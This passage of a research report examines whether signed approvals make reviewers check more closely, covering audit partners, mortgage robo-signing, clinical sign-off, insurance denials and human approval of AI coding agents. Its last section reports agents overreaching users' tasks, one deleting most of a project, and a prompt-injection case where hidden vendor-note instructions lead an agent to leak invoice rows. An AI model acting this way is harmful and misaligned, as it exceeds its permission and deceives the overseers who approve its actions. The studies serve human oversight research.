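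We would expect this pattern if naming makes partners more cautious without improving their judgment. But the naming rule may not be the only cause. Cunningham and colleagues left going-concern warnings out of their measures because a new accounting standard on managers' disclosure of going-concern doubts took effect at about the same time.

Naming audit partners publicly may also change which partner does which audit. Deng, Kim and Ye model this in *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, using a firm with two partners of uncertain ability and two clients, one complex and one simple. A partner who succeeds with the complex client may get a better job offer, but only if outsiders know who led the audit. To avoid losing its stronger partner, the firm may therefore give her the simple client and accept a worse audit of the complex one. If partners bid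 for clients themselves, they undercut each other at first to get the complex client and charge more later. These predictions come from a model that assumes partners never shirk, so it leaves out the problem the rule was meant to correct. They also depend on the names being public, and the payments Reid approves will not be on a public website where rival employers could see them.

### Two signatures in Taiwan

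Since 1983, Taiwan has required two partners to sign a public company's audit report. Lin and Duh, in *The Effect of the Dual-Signature Requirement on Audit Quality*, argue that this might help because two partners have more to lose than one, may notice different things, and would be harder for a client to collude with. They compared the years around the change and found that auditors with a co-signer issued more modified opinions, including qualified ones, but only for companies listed on the stock exchange. Investors also responded more strongly to reported earnings after the change.

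That result is more encouraging than the flight simulator experiment, where a second person did not significantly reduce errors. Two partners who bring different knowledge to an audit lasting weeks have more chance to complement each other than two people watching one screen. But the study's measure of better auditing is a higher rate of modified opinions, and the American going-concern warnings show that auditors can become more critical and less accurate at the same time. The data also come from 1981 to 1985, when Taiwan's capital market and laws were still developing. A firm considering a second approver would want to know how many bad payments the second person caught after the first had passed them, which can't be determined from Taiwan's audit reports.

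### Executives who certify their own accounts

The PCAOB compared its proposed partner signature to the certificates that chief executives and finance chiefs have had to sign since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron and WorldCom accounting frauds. Each executive certifies that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially false statement. An executive who wilfully signs a false certificate can be fined up to $5 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years. The certificate's wording works like the approval statement suggested for Reid.

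Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act companies managed their profits less through accruals and more through real decisions, such as cutting discretionary spending. If certification contributed to this shift, it may have led companies to manipulate profits in ways that are harder to prove involved a false statement. But the Act also created the PCAOB, tightened auditors' independence and required reports on internal controls, so comparing the periods before and after 2002 cannot isolate the effect of certification.

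In the summer of 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the heads of several hundred large companies to swear to their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no detectable market reaction to the certifications, so investors apparently learned little from them. Share prices don't show whether the executives read their accounts more closely before swearing to them.

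Many executives responded to the Act by asking the managers below them to certify their own divisions' figures. This can involve people who know the numbers, but it can also lead each signer to rely only on the signature of the person below. Either could happen at Reid's firm if she asked the warehouse manager to sign for every delivery before she signed for the payment.

### Ten thousand affidavits a month

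American mortgage companies provided the clearest case of people signing documents without reading them, a practice that became known as robo-signing. In many states, to seize a home, a lender must go to court and file an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone with personal knowledge of the debt. After house prices collapsed, companies needed enormous numbers of affidavits and had small teams of employees sign them.

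Jeffrey Stephan, who led such a team at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or roughly one a minute over 21 eight-hour days. He did not inspect the attached exhibits or sign in front of the notary who certified his signature. In 2010 a Maine court ruled that the lender's side had presented one of his affidavits in bad faith, and ordered it to pay the homeowner's legal costs.

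Stephan's conduct was common. In their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011), the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators examined 14 mortgage companies and found that signers often had not checked the documents and lacked the personal knowledge they swore to have. The housing department's inspector general reported in 2012 that Wells Fargo employees had signed as many as 600 documents a day.

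These signers gave their names under oath, and a false oath is a crime, but that was not enough to make them read the documents. The reading model from earlier may explain why. The regulators found that the borrowers in the files they sampled were seriously behind on their loans. The central claim in an affidavit was therefore usually true, and a signer who read it would seldom have stopped a foreclosure. Most homeowners did not contest their cases, so hardly anyone asked a signer what he had checked. And at one document a minute, signers could not have read each one and still met their target. Someone who approves a reliable AI agent's requests could easily face the same conditions.

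At DocX, a company that processed mortgage documents, employees signed in each other's names. Its founder, Lorraine Brown, went to prison for five years over a scheme that involved more than a million documents. Personal cryptographic keys would have made it much harder to sign as someone else, if the staff had not shared them. Such keys would have made no difference to Stephan's affidavits, because he signed those himself.

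In 2012 the five largest mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement left the signature itself unchanged but addressed the time signers took, their incentives and the chance that someone would check their work. Signers now had to review the company's records themselves, and the companies could no longer pay staff in ways that rewarded haste. At least every quarter, separate employees had to check a random sample of affidavits.

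### When the firm already knows who signed

GMAC already knew who signed its affidavits, and every audit firm already knew who led its audits. In the Journal of Accountancy (2014), Cindy Fornelli, who headed a body representing audit firms, objected to the naming rule, arguing that partners already answered to their firms, audit committees, regulators and investors. The regulator largely agreed that partners were already accountable. In its Federal Register notice (2016), it listed internal performance reviews, regulatory oversight and the risk of lawsuits as existing reasons for care, and noted that some firms closely track the quality of each partner's past audits. It expected public naming to add a further risk to partners' reputations.

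The board also tried not to increase partners' legal liability, which is partly why it moved their names from the audit report to a separate form, according to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rules* (2016). So neither the firm's chance of tracing an error to the partner nor the legal penalty changed much, and the reading model would predict little change in behaviour.

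Cunningham and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weak American results. Partners may already have been about as accountable as is useful, or a name on a separate form may have less effect than a signature. Results from Canada and the Netherlands make the second explanation less convincing, because printing the name in the report and requiring a signature did not produce a broad improvement either. The Canadian result also casts some doubt on the first explanation. Bédard and colleagues chose Canada partly because its auditors work under less regulatory pressure than American ones, which should have left more room for improvement. Canadian auditors may still have had enough internal supervision for a published name to add little.

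There is some evidence that naming works where the stakes are already high. After the American rule, abnormal accruals fell more at companies with weak internal controls and at those with a greater risk of lawsuits. Errors are more likely at these companies, and missing one has worse consequences for the partner. But the pattern did not hold across the other measures, and with so many combinations tested, a few would look significant by chance.

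Naming audit partners can also create new consequences. In *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Aobdia, Castellani and Richardson report that when one of a partner's clients restates its accounts, shares in the partner's other clients earn about 0.86 percentage points less around the announcement than those of other companies affected by the restatement. This gives those clients a reason to complain about the partner that they lacked while her name was private. Investors need a record of past audits before they can judge a partner, so the effect takes time to build, and studies of the first year could have missed any extra care it eventually produces.

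Reid's bank login already identifies her to her employer. If the signed receipts stay in the firm's own log, she is in a position like that of an audit partner whose firm always knew who led the audit, and the audit studies give little reason to expect her to check more. Her position would change if the receipts also went to someone who had a reason to ask about a payment but hadn't known who approved it, such as the firm's outside auditor.

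## Electronic sign-off in medicine: trials and records of practice

Doctors sign electronically all day, for prescriptions, notes, referrals and test results. Researchers have run randomized trials on doctors during their ordinary work, which the audit studies could not do with audit partners. Most of this evidence concerns a doctor's own decision about a patient, so it applies to Anna Reid only indirectly. Insurance doctors who sign denials selected by software, and doctors who send messages drafted by a language model, are much closer to her situation.

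### What a clinician's signature can mean

In the satirical article *Electronic health records*, Victoroff (2012), a physician who advises on malpractice risk, imagines how different people understand one electronic signature on a patient's record. The plaintiff's lawyer takes it as an oath that the doctor weighed every word and blank space. The defendant concedes only that he was once able to edit the text. A doctor who co-signs other people's notes considers the act "purely ceremonial" and sees no reason to read them. The IT specialist knows the time of signing to the millisecond but not who was at the keyboard because, as the nurse explains, everything done at that terminal all day is recorded under the name of whoever logs in first.

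A signature can mean "I wrote this", "I checked this", "this may go ahead" or only "I saw this", and the same click can record any of them. In a dispute, the signer and the reader can each choose the meaning that suits them. For example, a junior doctor might click to keep the ward moving, meaning only "I saw this", and a lawyer may hold her to the strongest meaning five years later.

The ambiguity also affects how closely people check a document, because that depends on what they think they are confirming. Someone who believes that her click only moves the document to the next desk has no reason to read it, even if the system reliably records her name.

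Victoroff asks why anyone needs a signature when the login data already identifies the user. One answer is that a signature can also record what the user meant, but only if the software states it explicitly. The suggested statement about comparing account numbers would do that for Reid.

### Doctors who had to write down a reason

The best evidence from medicine that accountability can improve decisions comes from a trial of antibiotic prescribing. Antibiotics don't help with colds, influenza or most acute bronchitis, yet doctors often prescribe them. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports this trial, which randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, some or all of three interventions for 18 months.

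Under "accountable justification", a clinician who ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses saw a prompt to explain why in her own words. Her answer went into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If she left the box empty, the record showed "no justification given". If she cancelled the prescription, she did not have to explain. Under "suggested alternatives", the software offered other treatments. Under "peer comparison", clinicians received a monthly email that compared their rate of unneeded prescriptions with that of the best performers. Every group, including the control group, received education about the guidelines.

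| Intervention | Unneeded antibiotics at the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points, not significant |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

According to Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017), the two effective interventions prevented one unnecessary prescription for every eight patients.

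Every prescription in the trial already had a named prescriber, including those in the control practices. The trial therefore shows that asking clinicians for a reason in their own words can add something to a signature, but it does not show what a signature does by itself. The prompt was also a form of process accountability, because clinicians had to explain their reasoning before they finished the order.

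The reason they prescribed fewer antibiotics is less clear. They may not have wanted a colleague to read a weak excuse. But cancelling the order was also the quickest way to get rid of the prompt, so annoyance may explain some of the effect. The reason hardly matters in this trial, which counted only visits where the guidelines advised against an antibiotic. It would matter for Reid, because most of the payments she sees are genuine. If she were tested the same way, on fraudulent payments alone, she could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

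The clinicians probably also knew the right answer already. According to the trial's published plan, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, education may achieve little if doctors overprescribe despite knowing the guidelines. A doctor who tries to justify an antibiotic for a cold and can't think of a reason has learned something useful. But Reid could write "regular supplier, usual amount" in good faith about an invoice with a thief's account number on it. A box for recording where she had checked the account number would probably help her more than one for recording why she approved the payment.

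Much of the improvement came without any prompt, since the control group's rate also fell by nearly half. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a smaller pilot of the same three interventions, found an even larger overall fall, from 24.7 to 5.2 percent in a year, but none of the interventions had a significant effect on those prescriptions. This may be because the clinicians had taken an educational module and knew that researchers were monitoring them, which left the interventions little to improve.

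### What happened when the prompts stopped

CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* covers the year after the researchers ended the interventions. The rate of unneeded prescriptions in the justification group rose from 6.1 to 10.2 percent, while the control group's fell from 14.2 to 11.8 percent. These starting figures differ slightly from those in the table because the follow-up used a different statistical model. The gap between the two groups shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. The peer comparison group's rate rose only from 4.8 to 6.3 percent and stayed significantly below the control group's.

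The researchers suggested that clinicians quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared, whereas those who had received the emails may have come to see careful prescribing as part of being a good doctor. If so, having to give reasons did not create a habit. This matters less for signed authorizations, because a firm would normally keep the prompt in place. The effect lasted a year and a half while the prompts were on, much longer than any laboratory experiment on automated aids has run.

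The prompts were also rare. The clinicians had 7,489 visits for these illnesses in the follow-up year, or about 30 each if all 248 were still taking part. Only an antibiotic order would have triggered a prompt. The trial therefore supports Schrock's plan to reserve signatures for unusual actions better than it supports asking for a reason forty times in a morning. Asked that often, Reid would probably be pasting in the same sentence by the hundredth payment.

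### A signed promise on the wall

An earlier trial did involve signatures. Meeker, Knight and colleagues (2014), in *Nudging Guideline-Concordant Antibiotic Prescribing*, recruited 14 clinicians at five Los Angeles clinics. Half signed a letter to their patients promising to avoid antibiotics likely to do more harm than good. An enlarged copy, with the clinician's photograph and signature, hung in the examination room for 12 weeks.

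The share of patients who received an unneeded antibiotic fell from 43.5 to 33.7 percent for clinicians with a poster and rose from 42.8 to 52.7 percent for the others. The posters' estimated effect was a reduction of 19.7 percentage points. Clinicians did not seem to protect themselves by changing the diagnosis to one that justified an antibiotic. They also did not prescribe fewer antibiotics to patients who needed them, which addresses the worry that people under pressure just refuse more.

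The effect is large but uncertain. About half of it comes from the rise in the control group, and the result depends on 235 visits made while the posters were up. Nobody tested the same poster without the signature and photograph. Earlier trials of ordinary posters had weak or negative results, so the personal commitment may have caused the effect, but those trials also differed in other ways.

Patients could also see the signed poster, which showed the doctor's face and a promise not to prescribe antibiotics needlessly, whereas the signatures on Reid's receipts had no such audience. If public commitment explains the result, Reid's firm could come closer to reproducing it by telling its suppliers that she never changes an account number without phoning them first.

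### Test results that doctors opened but did not follow up

When a scan or blood test is abnormal, many record systems send the doctor an alert and log when she opens it. The log entry is a form of sign-off that she saw the alert. Singh, Thomas and colleagues traced 1,196 alerts about abnormal scans in the US health system for veterans to find out whether anyone acted on them (*Timely Follow-up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, 2009).

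Clinicians failed to acknowledge 18.1 percent of the alerts. After four weeks, 7.7 percent of all patients had not received timely follow-up. The share was 7.3 percent when a clinician had acknowledged the alert and 9.7 percent when nobody had, a difference that could easily be chance. About 71 of the 92 patients without follow-up therefore had a record showing that a clinician had opened the result. A hospital that checked only for unopened alerts would have missed most of these patients.

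The odds that nobody followed up were roughly twice as high when the alert went to two clinicians instead of one, as we would expect if each relied on the other. Follow-up was much more likely when the radiologist also told the clinician in person or by phone. Neither finding comes from an experiment, and radiologists probably call about the most worrying scans, which doctors would follow up anyway.

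How often test results are missed depends heavily on the setting and on what counts as follow-up. *Factors influencing digital review of pathology test results in an inpatient setting* gives estimates ranging from 6.8 percent of abnormal-result alerts in one study to 62 percent of abnormal glucose screening tests in another.

A missing response can also have a cause outside the doctor's control. *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records* (Singh, Wilson and colleagues, 2009) examined why doctors at one large clinic often failed to respond to positive bowel cancer screening tests. Because the software was misconfigured, more than a third of the positive results never reached the patients' primary care doctors. After the team corrected the fault, the share of patients without timely follow-up dropped from 29.9 to 5.4 percent. Making those doctors more accountable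 would have punished them for not responding to results they never received.

Logging who has opened a result is still useful. *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results* reports that, before an Australian emergency department introduced electronic acknowledgement, its staff had documented seeing 1,167 of 1,654 radiology reports on discharged patients. The records didn't show whether anyone had looked at the other 487. An acknowledgement log would give a manager a list of results to follow up, though a logged acknowledgement doesn't mean that the patient got treatment.

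### Accounts that other people use

A sign-off record is also accurate only if the named person did the signing. Hassidim, Korach and colleagues asked medical staff in Israel whether a colleague had ever given them a password (*Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*, 2017). Of the 299 who answered, 220 (73.6 percent) said yes, including all 45 junior doctors in specialist training and 38 of 66 nurses.

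The survey can't establish how common sharing is among medical staff in general. About 2,500 people saw the invitation and roughly one in eight replied, many of them through Facebook groups. The question covered a whole career, so a senior physician might have been remembering her student days. (One of the survey's seven authors was Dan Ariely, who also co-wrote the retracted paper on signing first.)

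Students and interns often said they borrowed passwords because they had no account of their own but needed the system for their work, or because their account did not let them do what the ward expected of them. Students can change departments every week, and account registration is slow. They were borrowing passwords to get patients treated, so a threat of punishment might have slowed care without giving them the access they lacked.

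In hospital interviews reported in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most staff denied sharing their login details, but five members of the support team said it happened. One physician could imagine a busy colleague answering the phone and telling the caller, "Just fix it, I'm busy." The record would then show that this colleague had ordered the drug.

Hassidim and colleagues warn that people can leave a smartcard for the next user just as they pass on a password, although sharing a card should be harder because the owner has to part with it. They also warn that fingerprint checks may drive staff back to paper. In England, the National Health Service gives its staff smartcards with personal cryptographic keys, but in 2007 Computer Weekly reported that one trust in Warwickshire was letting emergency staff share them because logging in took 60 to 90 seconds. Some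 doctors in the Netherlands interviewed for *Benefits and problems of electronic information exchange* said that someone had already hacked the national identity card for health workers.

A colleague can't easily borrow the key on Reid's phone, but he can ring her and ask her to tap "approve" on something he has checked. The receipt would correctly show that she had signed, but it wouldn't identify the colleague who made the decision.

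### Insurance denials signed in batches

American insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but in many states a doctor has to review the claim first. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the largest insurers, handled some of these reviews. Its system, PxDx, checked claims against a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for each diagnosis. Claims that did not match went to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took about ten seconds.

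Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, with an average of 1.2 seconds spent on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. This would have taken her about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds per claim, compared with about 2,000 hours, roughly a full working year, at one minute per claim.

These doctors were traceable. Their names appeared on the letters to patients, and Cigna measured their speed with a monthly scorecard of the cases they had cleared. The company expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal, and the bills were typically a few hundred dollars, so a doctor who wrongly denied a claim would seldom hear about it. The reading model would predict little reading here, as it did for the mortgage companies' affidavit signers.

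Nick van Terheyden, a physician, was one of the few who kept appealing. Cigna had refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed his vitamin D deficiency, after his claim failed to match a list. A second company doctor upheld the denial, saying he had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Someone had to read his record to see what was wrong with the denial.

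Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that PxDx sped up payment for routine screenings. It also denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company said that its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before signing, and that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate.

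Many of the denials may well have followed the company's policies. Comparing two codes takes little time, and software does it more reliably than a tired doctor. But if that is all the review involves, the doctor provides a signature without the medical judgment that the rules on physician review are supposed to secure.

Patients sued Cigna in 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits but let some of them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and competed unfairly. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed March 2027 as the end of arguments over whether the case could proceed as a class action. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit against Cigna is under way in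 Connecticut.

Some states have tightened their rules. Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, whatever an AI system recommends. An Arizona law that took effect in the summer of 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and to exercise independent medical judgment. Because the Arizona law specifies how the review must be done as well as who must do it, signing denials in batches should not satisfy it. But to enforce it, a regulator would need evidence of how the doctor reviewed the claim, such as which documents she opened and for how long.

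### Signing what a language model has drafted

PxDx matched codes against a list. Doctors now also sign text from language models, which write replies to patients and turn recorded consultations into notes. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) tested how well doctors check such drafts. Twenty primary care doctors answered simulated patient messages using AI-written replies that they could edit, rewrite or send unchanged. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts.

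Each error got past 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors. The doctors sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited. They were practising doctors working within their own expertise, so they should have been better placed to catch an error than Reid is with a payment. But there were no real patients, and the doctors may have read faster than they would at work. The experiment also had no group that sent messages anonymously, so we can't tell whether the doctors would have checked less without their names attached.

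Evidence on clinical notes is less direct. Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians in Los Angeles to use one of two AI note-writing systems or to continue as usual. Physicians who used the systems reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies in the notes, but they could report only the errors they noticed. The trial mainly measured note-writing time and how the doctors felt about their work.

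A hospital can easily compare each draft with the version the doctor signed, but edits are an unreliable sign of whether the doctor checked it. A good draft needs no edits, and a doctor who knows that the hospital is counting edits can change a few words without checking the dose. Planted errors, like those in the message experiment, measure checking more directly, although the hospital would have to make sure that none of them reached a patient's record.

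## How people approve the actions of AI agents in use

Researchers have also planted errors among the requests that AI agents send to people for approval, which brings the evidence much closer to Anna Reid's position. Most of this evidence concerns programmers. A coding agent writes and runs software on the programmer's computer, where one bad command can erase files or publish a password. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally required users to approve every file change and every command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

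Users approved 97 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness. If an agent errs once in 200 requests, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 percent of them.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

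Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command. About 17 percent refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5 percent did after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like fatigue or habit, though some of it could come from differences between testers, if those who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

The researchers gave the same commands to an automatic check, a separate AI classifier that reviews each action before it runs. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The published figures are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

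| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the check and the tester to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. The testers mostly refused commands that the check also blocked, so adding a person's approval to the check helped very little here.

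The experiment has several limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no personal stake in the outcome. They might have been more careful with their own files, or less careful with nobody evaluating them. None of them signed anything. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how many harmless ones the check would have blocked.

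Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and may have done different kinds of work under each.

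### Why users rejected more plans than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users rejected 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of individual prompts, so the same population of users doesn't approve everything. The gap doesn't prove that people are better at spotting danger in a plan, since a user may reject a safe plan because she wants the work done differently.

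Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, offer a likely explanation. They interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company. The developers put effort into planning because it reduced the work of reviewing and repairing code later. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. Afterwards, many treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, which is risky because agents sometimes depart from their plans.

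Users also see a plan once per task, in ordinary language, while they still have the goal in mind. Reid might likewise think harder about a standing mandate than about the fortieth payment under it. Software would then have to compare each payment with the mandate, since she could not assume the agent had kept to it.

One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about reading and approving every line of code for serious projects, because coworkers in meetings relied on the developer to know exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes built only for a demonstration. Both developers would presumably have been easy to trace. The careful one also expected questions, as did the participants in the experiments where accountability worked. But these are only two people, and code for a serious project deserves more care whether or not anyone asks about it.

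### Switching the prompts off

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue," in which people face so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Many users respond by getting rid of the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Five percent allowed any command. Another 43 percent had rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing anything run through the programming language Python. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts bypassed.

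In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including confirmed damage, demonstrated attacks and known weaknesses. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had let the agent act without asking in 80 reports, and the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action in 31, with some reports involving both. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

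People are more likely to report a disaster than an uneventful session, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often switching off prompts causes harm. But they show why leaving the prompts on may not be enough. A request to run a program called "setup" looks routine, and even a user who reads it carefully will learn little about the code they authorize by approving it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design of agents wears down the abilities people need to oversee them. Users have to pursue their own task while supervising a fast stream of actions, and they get less practice at doing the work themselves. Users also approve more actions when they are tired. If developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would weaken review further.

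The fall in refusals from 17 to 5 percent fits this argument's claim about fatigue. The fall happened within single sessions and a night's sleep might reverse it, so it doesn't show a lasting loss of skill. The training loop is a plausible risk, but Mitchell and colleagues only describe it and don't measure it in a deployed agent.

Approving fewer steps can also be a sensible way to supervise. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier analysis of millions of interactions, in which experienced users let the agent approve more of its own actions but also interrupted it more often. They may have stopped reading routine prompts and watched instead for signs that something was wrong. This works only if users can see the problem in time, and a payment to a thief's account looks like any other payment as it goes out.

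### Giving the approver better evidence

A clearer screen might help people who are still willing to read it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with requests that were often dangerous because of earlier steps. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals from some supplier invoices. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note make the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user can recognise the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

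Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The researchers divided them equally among four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
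| Those details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen had a single statement that the file came from the full invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer still had to decide whether the user had forbidden this.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence seemed to help further. The estimated reduction compared with the log was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it could have made no difference. When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

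The increase in blocked legitimate requests looks small in the table, but it matters more when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose a firm handles 10,000 requests, 50 of them unsafe. At the volunteers' approval rates, replacing the short description with the consequence screen would block about 15 more unsafe requests and about 580 more legitimate ones. The real numbers would probably differ, because people who rarely see an unsafe request tend to refuse less. The estimate for legitimate requests is also based on a difference of only seven approvals out of 120.

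Reading time also doubled. With forty requests in a morning, Reid would spend about 22 minutes on approvals instead of 11. A firm that wanted the better decisions would have to give her another 11 minutes.

### Letting people write the rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested an unsigned version of a standing mandate on 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and a trip to the airport. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

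One group approved or refused every action. Another group decided only on the ten actions that an AI reviewer referred to them, including all seven that overreached. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Group | People | Overreaching actions blocked | Average number of prompts |
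|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 60% | 18.0 |
| Decided on actions from the AI reviewer | 44 | 54% | 10.0 |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 40% | 10.9 |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the smallest share of overreaching actions. After statistical adjustment, their rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve each action, with a 95 percent interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. The difference from the group with an AI reviewer was less certain. All three groups allowed nearly all the necessary actions, with rates of 94 percent among people asked to approve each action and 97 percent in the AI reviewer group.

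The rules offered little protection because people set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed the decisions. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40 percent in the group that was asked to approve every action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in the rules group, people had approved 133.

This comparison of approval rates is not quite fair, since people who had chosen "never" did not see those requests. But the table counts the actions that "never" rules blocked, and the rules group still did worst. The rules may have made people feel protected already, but the experiment didn't test this. Yan also recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar among the 94 participants from the original recruitment.

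An action can also overreach without causing harm. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and between 84 and 100 percent of the people asked approved it. Excluding that call, people in the rules group still approved 61 percent of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 32 percent in the group asked to approve every action.

For Reid, the mandate "ask me about new suppliers" postpones decisions, perhaps until a busy morning. A rule that no payment may go to a new account until the supplier has confirmed the account by phone leaves less to decide later.

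People might be more willing to grant an AI agent lasting permission when they can limit what it covers. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual buttons ("allow", "deny" and "always allow") with a system that offered limited permissions, such as searching only one folder. Sixteen people tried both. They granted a lasting permission in 46.3 percent of their decisions with the limited options, compared with 13.3 percent with the usual buttons. The limited-permission system let 41.9 percent of the agent's actions run without another prompt because an earlier permission covered them.

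So the narrower options reduced interruptions for legitimate work while keeping each permission limited. In a separate test without human participants, which used 984 mostly artificial sequences of actions, the software let through 98.3 percent of the legitimate actions and caught 99.4 percent of those that crossed a limit. The user study measured which permissions people chose, not whether they would refuse more of the harmful requests that still reached them. Before the study, only 3 of the 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, but the group is too small to estimate how often people at work check what an AI system gives them.

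### From approving each action to automatic checks

In 2026, Anthropic moved most Claude Code users from per-action approval to automatic checks. It released the checks as a preview on 24 March, made them generally available on 10 July, and began making them the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Large companies could still decide for themselves whether to use the checks.

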